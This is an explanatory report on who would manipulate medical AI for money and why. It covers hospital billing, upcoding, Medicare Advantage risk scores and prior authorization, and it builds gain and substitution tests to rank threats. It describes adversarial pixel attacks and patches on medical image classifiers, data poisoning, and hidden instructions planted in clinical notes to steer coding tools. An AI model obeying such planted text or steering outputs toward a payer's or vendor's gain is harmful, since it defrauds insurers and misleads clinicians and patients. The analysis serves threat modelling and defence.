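# Who would manipulate AI in medicine and other professions, and why: building threat models from financial incentives

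## How healthcare money moves and where AI systems touch it

Hospitals, doctors and insurers in the United States now use AI to write up visits, propose billing codes, answer questions about treatment and sort payment requests. Many of these outputs help decide how much one organization owes another. Anyone who gains or loses money when an output changes is an interested party. A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and what an attack would cost them. Security researchers often start this list from the attacks that are technically possible. They can also start from the parties who would profit from a changed output, which requires knowing how the money moves.

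Providers are the hospitals and doctors who deliver care. Payers are the insurers and public programs that pay for it. Vendors sell software to both providers and payers. The most important payer here is Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly for each stay or service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays the providers. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible people chose a private plan. Medicare will pay these plans a projected $615 billion in 2026, an average of $16,242 per member, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

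### One hospital stay

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. A doctor examines her, orders a chest X-ray, treats her for four days and writes notes. When she goes home, the hospital's coders translate the notes into standard codes for one principal diagnosis (pneumonia), up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and any procedures. Grouping software then assigns the stay to a payment group, and Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount for that group. The amount doesn't depend on how long she stays, with some exceptions, such as extremely costly stays and early transfers.

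AI systems can now take part in most of this. An ambient scribe, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, may have written the first version of her chart. Imaging software may have marked a patch on the X-ray. If the doctor was unsure which antibiotic to use, a clinical question-answering tool could have recommended one, and decision support software in the medical record could have warned of a drug interaction. Another tool reads the finished chart and suggests codes. Scribes and coding tools are the best documented of these. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) report on a closed workshop of hospital, insurer and software executives, cites a recent survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

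MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) gives the basic formula for the payment. A national base rate, adjusted for local wages, is multiplied by a weight that reflects how costly patients in the group usually are. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the base rate for a hospital in an area with average wages is about $6,849 for operating costs and $540 for capital, or roughly $7,390 in total. These rates come from Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of the federal rule.

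Pneumonia has three payment groups, numbered 193 to 195 in the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The patient's secondary diagnoses determine which group applies. The table below combines invented weights with the real base rate. Its last column gives actual payments from *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), a brief by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

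| Secondary diagnoses | Group | Invented weight | Payment in the example | Medicare payment, fiscal 2019 (HHS OIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complication | 195 | 0.7 | $5,173 | $4,175 |
| A minor complication | 194 | 0.9 | $6,651 | $5,691 |
| A major complication | 193 | 1.3 | $9,607 | $8,505 |

The most serious secondary diagnosis generally sets the severity level for the whole stay. High blood pressure adds nothing to the payment, but acute respiratory failure counts as a major complication. If the woman was short of breath and her oxygen readings were borderline, a suggestion to code it is worth about $3,000 to the hospital. HHS OIG found that 54 percent of stays billed at the highest severity level reached that level because of a single diagnosis.

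Upcoding is billing for a more serious diagnosis or a costlier service than the patient's case supports. Some of it is fraud with falsified records, but in many cases two honest clinicians could code the same patient differently. This discretion is unusually easy to observe in English mental health hospitals, where clinicians place each patient in one of about 20 categories designed to carry prices. An algorithm suggests the category, and the clinician may override it. *Prospective payment systems and discretionary coding* (Moscelli, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) compared the algorithm's suggestions with clinicians' choices for patients first categorized in 2014/15. Hospitals differed systematically in how often their clinicians departed from the algorithm, but no observed hospital characteristic consistently explained the differences. The researchers had no data on what each category actually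 paid, so they could not test whether money drove the choices.

The same reasoning about error applies to AI coding tools. Random disagreement over codes, some of it upward and some downward, leaves a hospital's expected payment about the same, but a consistent lean in one direction changes it, even when each individual choice looks defensible. To detect upcoding, one would therefore need to know whether a tool's mistakes favor the party that bought it, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

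### Higher payment for sicker members

If the woman belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, Medicare also uses her diagnoses to decide how much to pay the plan. It pays more for members it expects to need expensive care, an arrangement called risk adjustment. Without it, plans would lose money on sick people and have a strong reason to avoid enrolling them.

In a February letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) explained how risk scores adjust payments to plans. Each member's risk score is the sum of numbers assigned to age, sex, other personal circumstances and certain diagnoses. CMS estimates those numbers from spending in traditional Medicare and scales them so that a person with average expected spending scores 1.0. CMS multiplies the plan's base payment by the score.

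Suppose a plan's base payment is $1,000 a month and the woman's score is 1.0, made up of 0.5 for age and sex, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.3 for heart failure. During the pneumonia stay a doctor also records chronic lung disease, which adds 0.3 and raises her score for the following year to 1.3. (These numbers are invented.) CMS cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9 percent to offset heavier coding, so the plan's payment rises from $941 to about $1,223 a month. The added diagnosis brings in nearly $3,400 over the year, whether or not her care costs the plan more. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) explains that a plan that bids below Medicare's local spending target also receives a share of the difference as a rebate for extra benefits, and that higher average scores increase this rebate.

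Doctors in traditional Medicare have much less reason to record every condition, because Medicare pays most of their claims by procedure. This creates a gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare in coding intensity, which is the number and severity of diagnoses recorded per patient, whether or not they are accurate. MedPAC attributes the gap partly to more complete documentation and partly to fraudulent data, and says the available data are often not enough to separate the causes. It projects that the gap will add $22 billion to payments in 2026.

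Plans can search old charts themselves for conditions that doctors never reported on a claim, a task software does well. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) limits this practice. From 2027, CMS will ignore most diagnoses that a plan submits from a chart review without linking them to a specific visit, with an exception for members who switch insurers.

An insurer therefore has opposing interests in the same chart. A long list of diagnoses helps it when Medicare sets its monthly payment but hurts it when the hospital bills it, at least where its contract with the hospital follows Medicare's payment groups.

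### The insurer's decision

Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. The stated purpose is to confirm that care is medically necessary. Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization widely. Traditional Medicare historically has not, but CMS is now testing it, with AI, on a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste.

The woman's emergency admission would not wait for an approval, but the two weeks in a nursing facility that her doctor wants afterwards might. Suppose the plan receives 100 similar requests, each for a stay that would cost it $6,000. PHTI puts a plan's cost of handling each submission at $40 to $50, so reviewing all of them would cost around $4,500. Plans initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, members or their doctors appeal 12 percent of denials and win 82 percent of those appeals, so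 about one of the ten denials would be overturned. The other nine would save the plan $54,000. The actual saving would be smaller, because some of these patients will get cheaper care that the plan does pay for and some doctors will submit a second request, but preventing a single stay would still cover the cost of all 100 reviews.

Providers use software to draft the justification, fill in the form and write the appeal, while insurers use it to sort requests and support the decision. Several participants at the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sets of software multiply the messages about one request. These are anonymous anecdotes from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody at the workshop offered a count. One product may also come to serve both sides. Highmark, an insurer, and Abridge, which makes ambient scribes, are developing a system meant to draft the note,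 check it against the insurer's policy and settle the authorization during the visit.

After care is delivered, the insurer reviews the claim. Some insurers now use algorithms to pick out doctors' visits billed at unusually high levels and pay for them at a lower level, the reverse of upcoding.

Drug and device makers have no part in these decisions, but they earn money whenever a clinician orders their product, so they have a reason to pay whoever influences the order. A kickback is a payment in return for recommending or ordering a product or service, and US law makes it a crime when federal health programs pay for that product or service. Kickbacks have traditionally gone to doctors, but paying a vendor whose software shows options to thousands of doctors could be more efficient.

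### Where someone can change an output

Steering means shifting a system's outputs toward someone's interest by any route, lawful or not. There are five places to do it.

1. Training data is the body of past notes, scans, codes and text from which a developer builds a model. The developer normally controls it, though much of the material originates with hospitals or on public web pages. Data poisoning is the planting of material there so that the trained model behaves as the planter wants.
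2. A retrieval source is a collection of documents that a system searches at the moment of answering, such as the journal articles behind a reply about antibiotics. The vendor normally chooses the collection, while researchers, guideline committees and drug companies write what goes into it.
3. The input for one case is whatever the system processes about this patient: her notes, her X-ray, a letter from another clinic. Clinicians and billing staff normally control it, with patients and outside senders supplying parts. Someone who can add a document can also add a hidden instruction, text that an AI system obeys in place of its user's wishes.
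4. Configuration covers thresholds, standing instructions, menus and defaults, for instance how strong the evidence must be before a coding tool displays "acute respiratory failure". The hospital or insurer that runs the system normally controls it, often with the vendor's help.
5. The design that the vendor ships includes what the developers optimized the product for and which options can appear on the screen at all. The vendor controls it, and a buyer may have no way to inspect it.

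Changing an AI system's configuration or design requires no break-in, because the people who do it have passwords, contracts and usually a respectable reason. Academic security researchers have rarely studied such changes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on attacks and defenses for healthcare AI in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They found that 43.8 percent of the studies dealt with adversarial examples, which are small alterations to an input that cause a model to misjudge it, and that 41.1 percent concerned diagnosis from images. Their list of attackers' capabilities includes control over training data, the model and the input, but not over retrieval sources or configuration.

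In the same survey, Chang and colleagues do consider motive. They name patients, practitioners, AI service providers, outside organizations such as insurers, and cybercriminals as possible adversaries, and suggest that the outside organizations may have the strongest financial incentive. But they assume these organizations have limited access to the models and would work through others. They also report that researchers usually assume an AI service provider might snoop on data but would not alter the model's behavior. The first assumption does not fit an insurer that configures its own claim-review tool, and the second does not fit a vendor that takes a drug maker's money.

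Which of these parties would bother to steer an AI system, given what they could gain and what they can already do without an attack? No hospital, insurer or regulator can guard all five places equally well, so which should they defend first?

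## Estimating who gains from a changed output

A party that would gain from a changed output may still leave it alone, because the attempt costs money, can fail and can end in court. Manipulation pays when

*share of attempts that succeed × number of decisions × gain per decision > cost + chance of detection × penalty*

All six numbers in this gain test should describe the same party over the same period, such as one hospital over one year. The penalty is everything the party would lose if caught: fines, repayments, customers and, for a provider convicted of a crime, usually the right to bill federal health programs.

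The logic goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who modeled criminals as weighing the gain from an offense against the expected punishment. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) applies it to medical billing. In its model, a provider bills honestly only if the extra payment for a costlier service is no greater than the chance of an audit times the penalty for failing it. The pneumonia patient's stay earns about $3,000 more with acute respiratory failure on the bill. If Medicare audited one such bill in 50, the penalty would have to reach $150,000 per false bill to deter the provider. The gain test adds a success rate, a cost and a number of decisions, because steering an AI system can fail, takes some work and usually affects many patients.

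Leder-Luis and Malani define healthcare fraud as any difference between the care an insurer considers appropriate, the care a provider delivers and the care the provider bills for. In upcoding, the provider delivers appropriate care but bills for more. Their example is the hospital chain Columbia/HCA, which in 2000 settled a case about billing simple pneumonia as severe pneumonia. In medical necessity fraud, the provider delivers and bills for more than the insurer considers appropriate. In substandard care, the provider delivers less than the patient qualifies for and bills the full amount. Leder-Luis and Malani treat kickbacks separately, because a kickback divides the profits from care among the people involved and doesn't have to change the care or the bill.

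AI tools now affect all three terms of this definition. A coding tool influences the bill, decision support influences the care, and an authorization tool influences what the insurer considers appropriate. But because the definition relies on the insurer's judgment, an insurer that wrongly refuses treatment commits no fraud under it. A threat model must therefore cover more than fraud. The gain test applies to an insurer's lawful choice of a threshold as well as to a forged bill, although the penalty on the right-hand side is smaller for the lawful choice.

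Large organizations seem to respond to expected penalties. Leder-Luis and Malani review two studies of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the US law that penalizes false bills to the government. Both found that the savings from deterrence were about ten times the settlements. For implanted heart defibrillators, settlements totaled $280 million and deterrence saved about $2.8 billion. Small firms respond less, since a firm with few assets can't pay a large penalty. Some scholars think professional norms matter more than financial incentives, and many doctors would not lie on a bill for any amount of money. A party that passes the gain test has a reason to steer the output but won't necessarily do so.

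The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate. Leder-Luis and Malani put healthcare fraud in the United States between $10 billion and $200 billion a year, a range too wide to work out what share the authorities catch. An analyst can often learn more by calculating what chance of detection would make the manipulation unprofitable, then asking whether anyone checks often enough to reach it.

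### A cheaper or lawful route

A profitable manipulation may still be a poor choice if the attacker could make the same money at lower cost or without breaking the law. The substitution test compares the attack's net gain with that of the best alternative.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised this objection to much of the research on fooling image classifiers. One popular example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Anyone who wanted the car to miss the sign could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another example was a check altered so that a bank's software would read a larger amount. A teller who compared the image with the transaction would reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery, which also fools the teller, may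 work better.

A hospital example with invented numbers shows how the two tests differ. Suppose that 200 pneumonia stays a year involve borderline oxygen readings, and that adding acute respiratory failure to the bill is worth $3,000 each time. The hospital could set its coding tool to suggest the diagnosis on weaker evidence. If staff accept half the suggestions, the change brings in 0.5 × 200 × $3,000, or $300,000 a year. Someone could instead plant hidden instructions in the notes so that the tool makes the same suggestions, but this would cost more and carry a higher penalty, because planted text is hard to explain innocently. The hospital could also add the diagnosis lawfully. If 40 of the 200 patients really did have respiratory failure that their doctors never wrote down, reminders would get it recorded.

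| Route | Added payment | Cost | Chance of detection × penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the tool's evidence threshold | $300,000 | $20,000 | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Plant hidden instructions in notes | $300,000 | $50,000 | 5% × $4 million = $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Remind doctors to record what they treated | $120,000 | $30,000 | none | $90,000 |

The hidden instructions pass the gain test but fail the substitution test, because the other two options earn more. A defender who applied only the gain test might spend the budget scanning notes for planted text while the hospital's own settings caused the harm. The threshold change narrowly passes both tests. If auditors doubled the chance of detection to 10 percent, the net gain from the change would fall to $80,000 and the honest reminders would become the most profitable option.

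The table treats the hospital as a single actor, but the manager who controls the threshold would not receive the $180,000 herself. She may get a bonus tied to revenue, or nothing, and she might lose her career. If one employee could do the steering alone, it is worth repeating the calculation with that employee's gains and losses.

### The attacks on medical images

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of building threat models from financial motives to research on medical AI. The preprint combines an experiment on image classifiers with an account of how American healthcare rewards fraud.

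The team built three classifiers, modeled on well-known published systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three used ResNet-50, a standard image network, which the team retrained on public medical images.

The main attack changed pixels by amounts too small to see. A program calculates, for each pixel, whether lightening or darkening it slightly would push the classifier towards the wrong answer. It shifts the pixels accordingly, pulls back any that have moved past a fixed limit, and repeats the process, in this case 20 times. The calculation requires the classifier's internal parameters. To imitate an attacker who lacks them, the team trained a second network of the same design, computed the changes against it, and tested the altered images on the original classifier.

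They also computed visible patches that an attacker could paste onto any image. As a control, they pasted patches from real images that the classifier had most confidently misdiagnosed. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, attacker knows the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, attacker does not know the model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
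| Computed patch, attacker knows the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, attacker does not know the model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Accuracy near zero means the attacker could dictate the answer. The control lowered accuracy far less, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the result.

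The attacker who "does not know the model" still knew its design, which is a generous assumption. Finlayson and colleagues defend it by arguing that most successful medical imaging systems used one of a few standard networks. The control is also a poor stand-in for the simplest fraud, which is to submit an image of another patient who has the disease. They did not test this, though they explain why it might fail. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the substitution by comparing the new image with earlier ones from the same patient, whereas the patient's own image with slightly altered pixels would still match.

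The experiment provides the share of attempts that succeed, which the gain test needs. It also suggests that the technical cost is low, since the team used an existing software library and published its own code. The other numbers depend on who would use the attack, which the preprint addresses through hypothetical scenarios.

### The scenarios under both tests

American dermatologists generally earn a fee for each procedure. Finlayson and colleagues cite one in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They imagine an insurer that responds by requiring an algorithm to confirm, from a photograph, that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter photographs of borderline moles to get surgery approved, and even an expert reviewer could not say that the algorithm had erred.

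This passes the gain test easily. There are thousands of decisions, the success rate is high and each image costs little to alter, although several thousand needless operations would look odd in the billing data even if the photographs were convincing. The substitution test is harder to pass. The Florida dermatologist needed no image attack, because his payment didn't depend on an algorithm. Even if it had, he could have photographed somebody else's melanoma, or submitted honest pictures of every doubtful mole and operated wherever the software wrongly supported surgery. Gilmer and colleagues call this second method a test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the errors that the model makes anyway. The experimental skin classifier misjudged about one unaltered image in eight. Altering pixels becomes worthwhile only once the insurer makes payment depend on the classifier,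 checks whose skin is in the picture, and has a model accurate enough that waiting for mistakes earns too little.

In the drug-trial scenario, a single decision could bring a very large gain. Before approving a cancer drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might require an algorithm to measure tumors on chest scans. The company running the trial could alter the scans so that its drug appeared to work. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug earns $1.67 billion within four years of approval. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing a failed drug would then be worth about $167 million in revenue, before subtracting the costs of making and selling it. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about $3.3 billion to outweigh that gain.

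Drug companies can lawfully improve their odds before a trial begins, for example by choosing favorable patients, comparisons and measures. Altered scans could rescue a trial that has already gone badly, which the lawful methods can't do. The company also handles the images, so it has the opportunity to alter them. This makes the drug trial the strongest of the scenarios, provided that the FDA relies on the algorithm alone. A radiologist who measured the same tumors by hand would probably notice a large discrepancy, though perhaps not a small one.

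In the insurer scenario, a federal rule obliges insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever an algorithm confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer adds noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify, and it saves money on every operation it avoids. But an insurer ordinarily has no need to alter images. It can deny the request, since few patients or doctors appeal. Finlayson and colleagues rule out that option by assuming that the insurer has no say over the coverage policy. Even then, it could ask for more paperwork or dispute some other condition of payment, at far less legal risk than falsifying medical images. A threat model should therefore include the insurer as an interested party, but it can leave out the image attack as something the insurer would do.

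Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, brought the argument to a wider audience the next year in *Science*, with legal scholars among the co-authors. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren of Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging applied the substitution test: "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly." Finlayson's position in the same report is fairly close to Lungren's. He described the billing games that hospitals already play as early forms of adversarial attacks, and expected them to continue against the AI tools that insurers were buying to stop them.

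Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected to the *Science* article's choice of suspects. Doctors often adjust what they enter into a rigid system so that it reaches the right decision, for instance to get a patient treatment that the rules should have covered. When the true diagnosis is uncertain, nobody can reliably tell such a workaround from an attack. Slee argued that the article's proposal for detecting altered images would stop both, and that the article largely neglected manipulation by insurers. His complaint is relevant to the gain test because a threat model commissioned by an insurer will tend to list doctors as the attackers.

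### Whether anyone has done it

The *Science* researchers said in 2019 that nobody had identified a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. Later research documents no case of someone altering a medical image to fool a classifier for money. In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* still presented the malicious use of such images as a theoretical possibility.

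The lack of reported attacks is only moderate evidence against the threat. A reviewer would have trouble spotting a successful attack on borderline images, and few people are looking for one. There may also have been little to attack, because the scenarios depend on insurers or regulators letting an image classifier make financial decisions.

Insurers do report a cruder kind of fraud. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes doctored photos and invented paperwork as "a few taps away" and reports that insurers admit their defenses have fallen behind. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that health insurers are building up their own AI defenses against synthetic fraud. A forger with a general-purpose AI tool can invent the whole record without knowing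 anything about the insurer's classifier.

The same pattern appears well outside medicine. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. Gradients are the pixel-by-pixel calculations that Finlayson's attack relies on. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues report searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites, fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data, and among the rest the team found decades-old tricks.

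Security researchers rarely report what an attack on machine learning costs in dollars. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with such attacks or defenses against them, and only three of those 88 gave a dollar cost. Researchers usually count the queries an attacker sends to the model instead. In a phishing contest scored this way, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. The third-placed team's method may be better for an attacker who pays people by the hour, so the cost in the gain test should include people's time.

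Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published examples of supposedly real-world attacks. Academics had staged some of them without malice, and success in others would not have served a realistic attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients.

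One reply is that simple attacks dominate only while they still work. Plain spam worked until filters learned its vocabulary, and then the remaining spammers misspelled the telltale words or put their message in a picture. Finlayson similarly argues that identity checks make altering a genuine photograph more attractive, because an insurer can then recognize a borrowed one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author with Gilmer, partly dissented in their paper. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them from one model to another. Finlayson's attack on models the attacker did not know shows that errors can transfer. Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their closing slide about whether real attackers compute gradients.

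Billing may be the first area where simple methods of fraud stop working. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, trained a program to modify insurance claims so that a fraud detector would accept them. It succeeded 99 percent of the time in the laboratory without access to the detector's training data or internal details. A provider writes its own claims, so it could use such a method without breaking into any system. Whether it would do so depends on how many ordinary inflated claims the insurer already catches, and on whether a modified claim still collects the full amount, which a success rate against the detector doesn't establish. An insurer that installs a better fraud detector should repeat the substitution test, because the new detector makes ordinary inflated claims less profitable.

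### Where researchers have looked

The survey by Chang and colleagues gives motives for five classes of adversary, which differ considerably under the gain test. A patient might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list, or a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis. The patient gains from a single decision, and that gain matters a great deal to them but is hard to express in dollars. A clinician can repeat the same manipulation with every patient, and can often observe how the system responds. The survey's example is a federal action against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

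Vendors and insurers can shift many decisions by changing one setting. For example, Practice Fusion, a medical records company, let a drug maker influence its software's alerts in exchange for money. Cybercriminals usually have less reason to change an AI's output, because they can lock a hospital's systems and demand a ransom regardless of what the AI recommends.

The attacks researchers study don't match these motives. Altered inputs and image diagnosis dominate the surveyed studies, while disease risk prediction accounts for 2 percent. Convenience is part of the reason. Finlayson and colleagues chose their three tasks partly because the images were public, and hospitals don't publish their billing systems. Chang and colleagues' table of attacks lists one study that altered the input to an automated medical coding model and none that poisoned such a model's training data, even though a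 single coding suggestion can be worth $3,000.

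## Providers: billing codes and AI documentation tools

Hospitals adjusted their billing codes to get more money from Medicare long before they could buy AI to help, and economists have measured how much they gained. They did this with clerks and paper charts, so an AI coding tool could increase the practice just by making it cheaper.

### Upcoding before AI

Upcoding is hard to measure because a hospital with more severe codes may just have sicker patients. Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, avoided this problem by studying a change in Medicare's rules. Until 1988, many diagnoses had two payment groups: a higher-paying one for patients who had complications or were over 69, and a lower-paying one for everyone else. Medicare then dropped the age criterion, which moved older patients without complications to the lower group. This raised the average cost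 of the patients left in the higher group, so Medicare raised the payment for that group. Recording a complication now earned much more for some diagnoses and hardly more for others, although the patients had not changed.

Hospitals recorded more complications where the reward for doing so had grown most, which brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or, except in elective cases, treated them more intensively.

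Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the highest-paying billing group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. Hospitals that convert may differ from others in many ways, but a change of owner doesn't make pneumonia in the area more severe.

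In Medicare Advantage, recorded diagnoses raise payments to the insurer, which depends on doctors to record them. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) compared counties as their residents moved from traditional Medicare into private plans. A county's average risk score rose as residents switched, even though switching doesn't change anyone's health. Geruso and Layton estimated that a member's score is 6 to 16 percent higher in a private plan than it would be in traditional Medicare. CMS's 5.9 percent cut to the scores roughly matches the bottom of that range. The effect was larger where the insurer and doctors belonged to the same organization.

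Kaiser Permanente is such an organization. In January 2026 its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations about Medicare Advantage diagnoses. According to the government, Kaiser searched members' past records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits, sometimes more than a year later. The doctors had allegedly not dealt with those conditions at those visits. The settlement includes no finding of liability. An AI coding tool does roughly the same thing when it searches the chart for a missing diagnosis and asks the doctor to confirm it, but it can do this before the first bill goes out.

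### How a fuller note raises the bill

Suppose a man with diabetes and high blood pressure sees his regular doctor. She discusses both conditions with him and renews both prescriptions, but she is running late and types a note that mentions only the diabetes. Doctors bill visits with established patients at one of five levels. One stable chronic illness treated with a prescription drug generally supports Level 3, while two generally support Level 4, which pays more. An ambient scribe that recorded the conversation would include the high blood pressure in its draft note. After signing that note, the doctor would correctly bill the visit at Level 4 instead of Level 3.

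Hospital stays offer more room for this, because a coding tool can also work from test results. After a birth, for instance, the steps might be these:

1. A routine blood test shows low hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The doctor expected this, prescribes iron tablets and writes nothing about anemia.
2. The coding tool compares the result with a threshold in its configuration. It displays "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", meaning anemia from sudden blood loss, with the test result beside it.
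3. The doctor accepts the suggestion. Coding rules allow a hospital to report a secondary diagnosis that someone evaluated, monitored or treated, and the iron tablets count as treatment.
4. Grouping software treats the diagnosis as a complication and assigns the stay to a higher-paying group.

Nobody in this sequence entered a false fact. Clinicians could disagree about whether slightly low hemoglobin after an ordinary birth deserves that diagnosis, but whoever set the threshold in step 2 largely decided the question for every patient.

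A tool can also raise payments by searching for missing diagnoses but not unsupported ones. Suppose 1,000 charts contain 60 missing diagnoses and 60 unsupported ones, each worth $3,000. A tool that corrects half of each kind leaves the total payment unchanged. A tool that corrects only half of the missing diagnoses adds 30 × $3,000, or $90,000. Every diagnosis it adds is correct, so a test of its suggestions would find no errors.

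The vendor may also profit from higher billing. Ambience Healthcare, which sells documentation software, is tying its fees to clients' clinical, operational and financial results, according to *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* (Pennic, 2026). If those financial results include billing revenue, the vendor earns more when its tool favors higher-paying codes.

### What a scribe earns

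The most widely repeated figure for a scribe's effect on revenue comes from one multi-hospital system. PHTI reported in April 2026 that after the system introduced an AI scribe in its clinics and emergency departments, Level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and Level 4 visits with established patients rose by 7 percent. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, repeats the same figure from PHTI's October report, so it should not count as a second measurement. PHTI took the figure from a validation study of Suki's scribe, and Suki has an obvious interest in a high number.

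A rough calculation makes the figure plausible. Insurers pay about $50 less on average when they pay for a visit at one level lower (Advisory Board, 2026). At that rate, $1,004 a month corresponds to about 20 visits moving up one level, or one per working day.

Advisory Board also cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which doctors who used a scribe each brought in roughly $3,000 more a year, a quarter of the Suki figure. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Blue Cross insurers, notes that one vendor advertises $13,000 per clinician per year. For a system with 500 doctors, the university's figure comes to $1.5 million a year and Suki's to $6 million. An analyst building a threat model should probably start near the low end, since the higher numbers come from companies selling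 the product.

Hospitals have reasons other than revenue to buy AI scribes. The Blue Cross researchers themselves call the benefits for doctors' satisfaction significant. But the time savings are small, about two hours per physician per year according to PHTI, so revenue must be part of the reason for many purchases.

PHTI's October report argues that the applications that suit fee-for-service payment have spread fastest. PHTI's executive director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens that administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them" (*The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, 2026). The head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but bring savings later, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026).

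Insurers' countermeasures may push the remaining providers to buy AI scribes too. If an insurer cuts payment for all high-level visits, a rural clinic without an AI scribe loses revenue even though it never gained any from AI. PHTI raises this as a question of fairness, but the cut can also give the clinic a financial motive to buy a scribe, since it may need one to recover the lost revenue.

### The Blue Cross estimates

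The insurers' evidence comes mainly from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of companies that cover about one in three Americans. Wennberg and colleagues, working with the association's data analytics partner, studied hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for members with commercial insurance. The participating plans had about 62 million members.

They limited the analysis to payment groups with more than one severity level and counted a stay as complex if it was assigned to a higher level. They then estimated what the 2024–2025 stays would have cost if the share of complex stays had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. Suppose, hypothetically, that a hospital admits 1,000 patients, and a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $14,000. If the complex share rises from 50 to 55 percent, 50 more patients cost an extra $4,000 each, and the method attributes $200,000 to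 rising complexity. It uses the same prices for both periods, so ordinary price increases don't affect the result.

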